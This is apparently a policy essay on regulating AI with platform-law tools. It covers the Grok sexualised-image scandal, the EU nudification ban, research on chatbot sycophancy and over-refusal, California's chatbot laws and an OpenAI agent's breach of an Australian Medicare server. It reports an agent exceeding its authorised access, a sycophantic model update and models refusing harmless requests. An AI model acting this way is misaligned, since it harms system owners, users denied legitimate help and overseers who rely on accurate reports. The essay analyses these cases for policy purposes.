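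Grok mostly did what its users asked, so the episode was mainly misuse. Whether it was also misalignment depends on the limits that xAI had set. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot writes that account's posts, so this is poor evidence of what the company intended. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, the model behaved much as xAI had chosen, better alignment methods would have changed little, and the dispute was about the "acceptable limits" in the definition of alignment.

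On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and about a week later it announced that nobody could ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. That looks like a block on one kind of picture, with little change to the model's other behavior. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

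### How governments responded

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent X a notice on 2 January (LiveLaw, *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI*, 2026). The ministry accused X of neglecting its due diligence under the IT Rules, and threatened to prosecute its officers and withdraw its safe harbour, the immunity it has for users' posts. It told X to remove the unlawful images, suspend the users responsible and report back within 72 hours. It also ordered a review of Grok's prompt processing, outputs, image handling and safeguards. The IT Rules that LiveLaw lists cover compliance officers, removal, complaints and technology to stop obscene material spreading, but none provides for an audit of a model. The ministry was therefore using its power over X's immunity for posts to demand changes to software.

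X asked for two more days and replied on 7 January. According to *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (Sinha, 2026), X's response described its takedown policies at length, but the government complained that the reply lacked details of enforcement and a plan for future technical safeguards. By 10 January X had deleted offending images and, according to press reports, about 600 accounts, and officials said the company had "accepted its mistake". Sinha thought the ministry, which had once sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices, took a milder tone than in earlier disputes, and connected this with Musk's influence in Washington.

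Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. It asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, kept such content away from users and removed it quickly. It also asked whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to block a service, but its officials said the bar for this would be high, according to Figueiredo's *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (2026).

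On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. It generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic or the user can share it with the chatbot's other users. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI. It is examining how xAI developed and deployed Grok, including whether personal data was used lawfully and whether there were safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

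Ofcom then tested Grok on X, the part of Grok that it could reach. Its researchers planned a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. Such an audit can show how a model tends to respond, much as an alignment test does, but by then X had already changed the behaviour that caused the scandal. In October Ofcom dropped its inquiry into X's duties to children, at least temporarily, to concentrate on illegal content. The case remains open, and another update is due by the end of the year, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

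The European Commission first ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, as Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* reported. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. In early December the Commission had still not decided the case, although Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

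In the United States, the states acted first. The law firm CMS noted in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI soon after Ofcom's. On 16 January he demanded that the company stop creating and distributing the images. A group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI later that month. Section 230 would probably not have protected xAI much, because its own model had made the images and the model's account had posted them.

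The most obviously relevant federal law was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. But the removal duty did not start until May 2026. The Act also deals with publishing images, so it does not forbid a company from offering a tool that makes them, and its definition of an intimate image would exclude many of the bikini pictures. Private plaintiffs have instead sued over the model itself. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and claims that it left out "industry-standard guardrails". No court has yet tested either allegation at trial.

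Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. Malaysia's regulator said X had answered its notices by pointing to tools for reporting images and had failed to address the risks in Grok's design. All three countries restored access by early February, after X promised better safeguards.

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | Law | What it asked for or examined | Latest reported stage |
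|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, electronics and IT ministry | Notice, 2 January | IT Act and IT Rules | Removal of images, suspension of users, review of Grok | X deleted images and accounts by 10 January |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Blocks, from 10 January | National communications and internet laws | Safeguards in Grok | Access back by early February |
| Britain, Ofcom | Investigation, 12 January | Online Safety Act | Risk assessment, prevention and removal on X | Open; narrower since 14 October |
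| California, attorney general | Investigation, 14 January | State law | An end to creating and distributing the images | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |
| EU, European Commission | Formal proceedings, 26 January | Digital Services Act | Assessment and reduction of the risks of adding Grok to X | Undecided on 3 December |
| Britain, Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation, 3 February | Data protection law | Use of personal data, and safeguards in Grok | Formal investigation |

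Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened a formal investigation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Vergnolle notes that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

### Posts, the model and the decision to release

A regulator could object to the pictures on X, to the fact that Grok would make them, or to the company's decision to release such a tool on a social network. India's removal order and the Take It Down Act cover the pictures. The Indian review, the British data protection inquiry and Malaysia's complaint about design were about the model. The Commission and Ofcom are looking at the release, since they are examining whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service. The French suspicion also concerns the release, or at least the motive for promoting the feature.

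The decision to release deserved more attention than most coverage gave it. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok passed that number of sexualised images within hours. Grok's advantage was that it worked inside a network that already had the victims' photographs, the people who wanted to humiliate them and an audience. Testing the model alone might have shown that it would undress people, but not that a million users would ask it to in the same week. A risk assessment of the whole service could have predicted that, so in this respect the approach of European and British platform law was better than testing the model alone.

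Britain offers the clearest evidence that the law determined the remedy, because two regulators with different statutes looked at the same company in the same weeks. Ofcom, whose Act covers shared content, investigated X, while the data protection regulator investigated how xAI had built Grok. The Act limited Ofcom's response to the standalone app, which its staff had noticed and were still demanding answers about from xAI. They explained publicly why the Act stopped them from going further, and said any change was up to the government and Parliament. If the platform frame had shaped how they saw the problem, one would expect them to have overlooked the app or regarded it as somebody else's concern.

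India's case suggests the opposite, since the ministry asked how Grok processed prompts even though its statute was about other people's posts. The law had more influence on the result than on the request. Deleted accounts are easy for a company to report and for a minister to announce, whereas the ministry had no power to inspect the model and no standard for judging a review if X had supplied one. X later changed Grok, but it is impossible to say how much of that was due to India, because by mid-January the company was also facing pressure from Ofcom, California and many angry users, as well as blocks in three countries.

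The Commission's case shows a different weakness. The Digital Services Act can apply to a chatbot built into X, but X decided what its risk reports covered and left Grok out. Vergnolle argues convincingly that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it can fine X for the omission, but any fine will come at least a year after the images.

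### Was content law the right tool?

A critic could object that the case shows no distortion, because the AI problem here really was a content problem. Sexual images of real people cause harm when others see them, and governments used content laws because those laws fitted the problem.

Much of this is correct. A woman who finds such a picture of herself wants it gone within the hour, and a removal rule gives her that, while an audit of the model would not. The network also needs rules whatever xAI does with Grok, because users post images from other tools. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it. So earlier fights with platforms probably did not mislead the officials who turned to content law in January, and the episode is weak evidence for the platform frame.

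Content law was not enough, and the objection goes too far only if it implies otherwise. The Center estimated that Grok was producing about 190 sexualised images a minute. India's rules at the time gave a platform 24 hours to act on a complaint about a sexual image. In those 24 hours, Grok would have made more than 270,000 others. Officials dealing with Grok seem to have understood quite quickly that somebody had to change the model or withdraw it. India's ministry asked for the review of safeguards in its first letter.

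Governments' choices are more revealing when they were free to write new rules. In February India amended its IT Rules for intermediaries to add a duty to stop users from creating prohibited synthetic images. EU legislators also decided to act against the tools themselves, but did so by banning certain products in the AI Act. Both measures went beyond removing posts. India may have used its platform law only because that was quicker than passing a new Act.

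### From Grok to the EU's nudification ban

The European Commission had proposed its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, six weeks before the scandal, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The proposal did not ban nudification tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Comments published by the Council of the EU show that by late February Ireland was telling other member states it supported using the Omnibus to add a ban. The European Parliament included one in its position in March and reached a deal with the Council in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) directly links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The order of events supports this, although complaints about nudification apps predated Grok's feature, and it helped that a suitable bill was already before the legislature.

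Grok's influence also shows in the wording, which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if making such material is the system's intended purpose. That test would catch an app that advertises itself as a nudifier, but would miss a general-purpose chatbot. The legislators therefore added a second test, which applies if two things are true:

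- the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This second test measures what a system tends to do when asked. To apply it, an official might upload photographs of volunteers, ask the system in a hundred different ways to undress them, and count how often it complies. The test applies even if nobody has posted anything, and whether the chatbot runs inside a social network or in its own app, so the ban covers the gap that stopped Ofcom. A user, whether a business or a person, breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

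It is hard to define how well safeguards must work to block such images "reliably". If users made 1.8 million requests and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, 1,800 pictures would still get through. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, will also have to address swimwear. On its face, a ban on exposing intimate parts does not cover a picture that puts a clothed woman into an ordinary bikini, which is what many of Grok's users had asked for.

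The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than enforcing the old ones, and evidence from the first day gives her doubts some support. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU that afternoon. The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge the law, but anonymous developers outside Europe may never pay a fine.

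The Commission therefore took its first step on 2 December under platform law, using the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification tools off their services. Even if the Commission cannot find an app's makers, it knows where users download the app.

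## What platform-style duties catch in chatbots, and what they cost

Grok's pictures harmed people outside the conversation, and anyone on X could see them. A chatbot can also harm its user in private, where there is no post for anyone to report. It may tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, or it may manipulate them, encourage self-harm, or foster a dependence that keeps them talking. These failures are the best argument for applying platform rules to AI. Officials had worried for years about feeds that hold teenagers' attention, so they already had a reason to worry about chatbots that do the same.

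### How training can produce flattery

If people prefer agreement, the score that developers use in training to predict their preferences will reward it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

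where β is how hard the training pushes the model towards high scores.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds, and before this training the model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing answers score one point more than corrections and β is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. If corrections score one point more, it agrees 14% of the time. The starting rate also matters, since a model that agreed once in a thousand times would still agree fewer than three times in a thousand after training that favoured agreement.

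Average scores can mislead a developer. If a few flattering answers score extremely high, strong training can favour them even though corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that scores often favoured agreement. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They used three tests to check whether the models gave up correct answers to maths and medical questions when challenged, echoed a user's opinions, or validated users excessively when giving personal advice. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate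 example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This is good evidence that users' preferences don't explain all of the flattery, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. The three models learned from fixed sets of preferences, whereas a commercial chatbot may learn from its own users' reactions. Developers also use existing models to write example answers, so one model's flattery could pass to the next before preference training starts. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' tastes. If so, a rule that covered only the use of customer ratings would miss much of the problem.

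How to measure sycophancy is also in dispute. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 versions of models, argues that counting changed answers mixes up how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. A regulator who asked for "the sycophancy rate" would have to specify which test to use.

### What flattery does to people

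In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would return. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have picked the sycophantic chatbot, even though it gave worse advice.

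The participants all lived in the United States. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so being challenged could account for part of the difference. They also measured intentions after one conversation, which does not establish lasting dependence. Still, the participants were ordinary adults with an average age of 38, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that only vulnerable people were susceptible. Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require "predeployment behavioral audits", and they cite social media as a warning against optimising for immediate satisfaction.

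### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

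Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The model's behaviour was misalignment by any reasonable reading, since OpenAI's own specification prohibited sycophancy. The update came about two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it cannot explain the conversations in his family's lawsuit. But OpenAI's account of the update is relevant to such cases. The company said the safety tests that could stop a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and this fault appeared with users who meant no harm.

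Rules based on complaints would have worked poorly here, because few people report a chatbot for agreeing with them. A duty to assess risks before release could have worked better, but only if it required the company to look for sycophancy specifically. OpenAI already had a review process, and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

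### Five tools from platform law

Each of these failures has at least one plausible counterpart among the duties that governments developed for platforms.

| Failure | Borrowed tool | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Risk assessment | The developer measures how often the model endorses false claims or bad behaviour | The developer usually chooses the test |
| Manipulation, such as making a user feel guilty for leaving | Outside audit | An auditor holds test conversations and checks the company's records | Nobody has an agreed measure of manipulation |
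| Encouragement of self-harm | Transparency report | The company publishes its crisis procedure and counts referrals to helplines | The count leaves out users whom the system missed |
| Dependence | Researcher access | Researchers compare months of use with users' wellbeing | Conversations are very private |
| Any of these, in children | Age protection | Time limits and stricter settings apply by default | Companies must check ages, and adults are left out |

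### California's companion-chatbot laws

California has adopted most of these tools. Its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers systems designed for human-like social interaction. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). It took effect in January 2026, and annual reports to the state start in July 2027, as Digital Policy Alert records. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if users might think otherwise, and have a procedure for conversations about suicide. For minors, the law also requires reminders to take breaks and bans sexually explicit material, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Injured users can sue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New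 Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

Disclosure is probably the weakest of these duties. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people identical advice and told some it came from a person and others it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but sycophantic advice affected their judgement just as much.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a much stronger law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote both laws, said it would prevent "another repeat of the social media disaster", according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed a ban on "addictive" social media features for under-16s the same day, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Memories of social media clearly influenced the politics. Yet the law's text, which GovBuddy's *SB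 1119* (2026) reproduces, deals extensively with how a model behaves.

From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. If it lets children use the chatbot, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the model from doing 14 things. These include:

- encouraging self-harm or disordered eating;
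- discouraging a child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern;
- claiming to be conscious or to have a special relationship with the child;
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

The flattery clause comes close to regulating a chatbot's disposition. A tester could give the chatbot the same weak essay a hundred times, half as the child's own work and half as a stranger's, and compare the praise. A company may still dispute how much praise is excessive, or claim that the clause restricts speech, a question the Garcia settlement left open.

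By default, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour per session and two hours per day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either notify a parent through a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The statute lets companies choose between the two, although Lecher reported that they will have to alert parents.

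Legislators weakened the law's transparency requirements before passing it. Digests published by CalMatters show that an earlier version would have sent every independent audit to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them. Under the final text, the attorney general can demand an audit only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will be able to read a company's own high-level safety policy, but probably not the auditor's assessment of it. OpenAI backed the bill, including the audits, in a letter to Newsom.

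The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be a fairly subtle change, so a company in the same position might decide in good faith that it did not need a new assessment. If it did one, it could at least use the flattery clause to decide what to look for. But that clause protects only children, and the adults in Cheng's experiments were also susceptible to flattery.

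### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test the chatbots for harm to children before and after release, make money from engagement, and enforce age limits.

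These are good questions about dependence, and the companies must answer them, which no outside researcher could require. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they do not accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any change to a chatbot. Such studies are also slow. The FTC began a similar one on social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, and companies could replace their chatbots several times over such a period.

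### How the tools worked on platforms

The most encouraging precedent is TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. On 22 April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. The missing assessment was enough for the Commission to act without proving that anyone had become addicted. A chatbot that gave children points for daily conversations would be just as easy to challenge, but a change in a model's tone, such as the one in GPT-4o, is much harder for a regulator to notice from outside.

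Published risk assessments have been less impressive. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first set under the Digital Services Act and found that companies wrote much more about users' posts than about the risks of their own designs, and gave too little data for readers to judge whether their remedies worked. X's failure to mention Grok in three annual reports fits this pattern. The pattern is a bad sign for chatbots, because nearly all of their risk comes from the company's own design.

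Under the Commission's detailed rules for the Act's audits, failing a single duty makes the auditor's overall opinion negative. A company with a missing form can therefore get the same verdict as one with a dangerous recommendation system, and readers have to search long reports for the difference. An audit of a chatbot would be more useful if it reported how often particular failures occur.

Transparency data can be unreliable even when there is plenty of it. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million moderation decisions that eight large social media platforms had reported to an EU database in its first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. California's reports on crisis referrals could be unreliable too. They could also be ambiguous, since a high number might mean either that a company detects distress well or that many of its users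 are distressed.

Researchers' access to data has depended on enforcement. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Access to unpublished data began even later and, at least in Germany, started slowly. Companies will have stronger privacy arguments for refusing access to private chatbot conversations.

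Some of these failures have more to do with money than law. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in companies and civil society. They largely agreed that good moderation requires consistency, context and accountability, among other things, but described chronic underinvestment and business incentives that conflicted with safety. The group was too small to represent the profession, and the workshops did not test any particular law. Sycophancy involves the same conflict between business incentives and safety, because users rate flattering chatbots more highly.

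### Short deadlines and lawful posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) tested whether short deadlines and heavy fines make platforms delete lawful posts. Once it applied in full, from January 2018, large social networks had 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful posts and usually seven days to remove other unlawful posts. Systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million.

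The companies left most reported items up. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of them, Facebook about 21% and Twitter about 11%. These figures do not show how many of the removed items were lawful, and companies often removed posts under their own rules without deciding whether the posts broke German law.

For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels and had those that later disappeared assessed under national law. In Germany, 99.7% of the missing Facebook comments and 98.9% of the missing YouTube comments were lawful.

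These numbers are weaker evidence against NetzDG than they seem. Most comments are lawful, so even random deletion would remove mostly lawful ones. Authors or page owners, rather than the platform, may also have deleted some of the missing comments. In Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG, about 95% of the missing comments were lawful. Most of the lawful comments that disappeared in Germany would probably have disappeared without the law.

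An Indian experiment gives better evidence of how companies respond to legal threats. In 2011 Rishabh Dara, working with the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven intermediaries. India's rules at the time set a 36-hour deadline. Six removed more than the law required. The sample was tiny and there was no comparison group without a deadline, but Dara knew the complaints were flawed because he had written them. India's limit is now three hours, which leaves even less time to spot a bad notice.

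### When models refuse too much

A chatbot's equivalent of over-removal is refusing a legitimate request. This can be harder to detect because nobody sees the answer the model did not give. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues tested dozens of models on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer under pressure to reduce either harmful answers or needless refusals may therefore increase the other.

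Adam's Law could create this pressure, because a child can sue a company over harm from certain violations but has no obvious claim if the chatbot refuses to discuss a parent's drinking. Legislators saw the danger and specified that the list of forbidden behaviour does not stop a chatbot from giving children information about abuse, neglect or bullying. Companies can also avoid checking ages by applying most of the child protections to everyone, which could leave adults with a chatbot as restricted as a child's. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, partly because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots, according to his message in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*.

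How often chatbots refuse political questions varies a great deal by country. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Sander Noels and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from every region, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

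Comparing finished models cannot establish that national law causes these differences. A Chinese model may avoid a subject because a regulator requires it, because its developer is cautious, or because censors had already removed the subject from the text it learned from. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models also refused more when asked in English, which suggests that censored Chinese text is not the whole explanation, but regulation, developer caution, or both could account for the rest.

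Differences among American companies show how much depends on the developer. In April 2025 xAI's Grok 3 answered 96% of the mostly political requests in SpeechMap, a public test of what chatbots will discuss, while the average for all the models tested was 71%. Grok's American competitors were subject to the same federal law. Google's limits on election questions are also hard to attribute to platform law, since they began in the United States. Google may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. Refusing can also be better than answering, as it would have been when ChatGPT invented a polling place for Senator Klobuchar.

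To isolate a law's effect, researchers would need to test the same model before and after the law took effect, in places with and without it. Adam's Law offers a chance to do this in July 2027. Starting now, researchers could ask a chatbot the same questions about depression from teenagers' accounts in California and another state, and see whether the answers diverge.

China has shown that a regulator can limit both failures to refuse and wrongful refusals. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers are to test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The first set serves Chinese censorship, and no democracy should copy it. Neither NetzDG nor India's IT Rules capped wrongful removals, but California could add a cap on wrongful refusals to the audits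 it already requires.

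## What platform-style duties miss: agents, hidden behaviour and undeployed models

When a chatbot flatters a child or refuses a harmless question, it produces an answer that a regulator can collect and count. Legislators wrote platform law for roughly this kind of harm. They assumed that the harm would involve an item of content, that a user had supplied or received it, that the service was open to the public, and that somebody could see the harm afterwards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which some or all of these assumptions were false. The best-documented incident began with a question about skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria.

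### The Medicare breach

OpenAI trains its models on research questions that they are supposed to answer from published statistics. In June 2026 it asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The company said the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

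The agent had trouble finding the figure, and early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read the server's internal files and settings and wrote a test file to it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

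This was misalignment in a plain sense, since OpenAI wanted an answer from public sources and the agent, in the company's words, "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The agent never stopped pursuing the goal it had been given, and all of its misconduct was in how it looked for the answer. If it had succeeded, its output would have been a correct statistic about skin medicines, which an output filter would have had no reason to block.

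OpenAI's models also reached three other Australian agencies' systems, and those cases are less clear. Agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is uncertain how much of that information was meant to be accessible. In New South Wales, a model used credentials supplied by the public crime-mapping tool it was accessing. The data the agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. A rule against unauthorised access would need to specify what an agent should do when it finds a system that has been left open.

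OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only because it reviewed its records after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review covered what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email the following afternoon.

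Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited the extra month because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The email it then sent reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Australian government therefore depended on OpenAI both to learn of the breach and for the first description of it, which was partly wrong.

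### The laws that ministers reached for

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September and said OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). OpenAI apologised the following week in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

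By then the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had started a review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, described the event as a non-public model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". The department told its reviewers to examine what AI companies must report and whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. It named four partners: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency), the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

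The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's regulator of online content, is not on that list because a break-in at a government server is obviously a matter for cybersecurity staff. The absence is still notable. If fights over platforms decided how officials understand AI, the influence should be easy to find in Canberra, since few democracies have fought the platforms harder. The commissioner took X to court in 2024 over a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church, and since December 2025 Australia has required the main social networks to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

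The proposals of 10 November are better evidence, because ministers were designing new law. They announced an AI safety regulator, changes to the criminal law, and mandatory safety and security protections, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies that breach their safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a direct response to the June incident, although Albanese called the incident's direct implications minor. The government expects to legislate in 2027.

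It also accepted all 18 recommendations of PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*. One is to consider mandatory reporting, within set times, of AI safety problems including "misaligned behaviour". That duty could apply even when an agent has not broken into any system. Another suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

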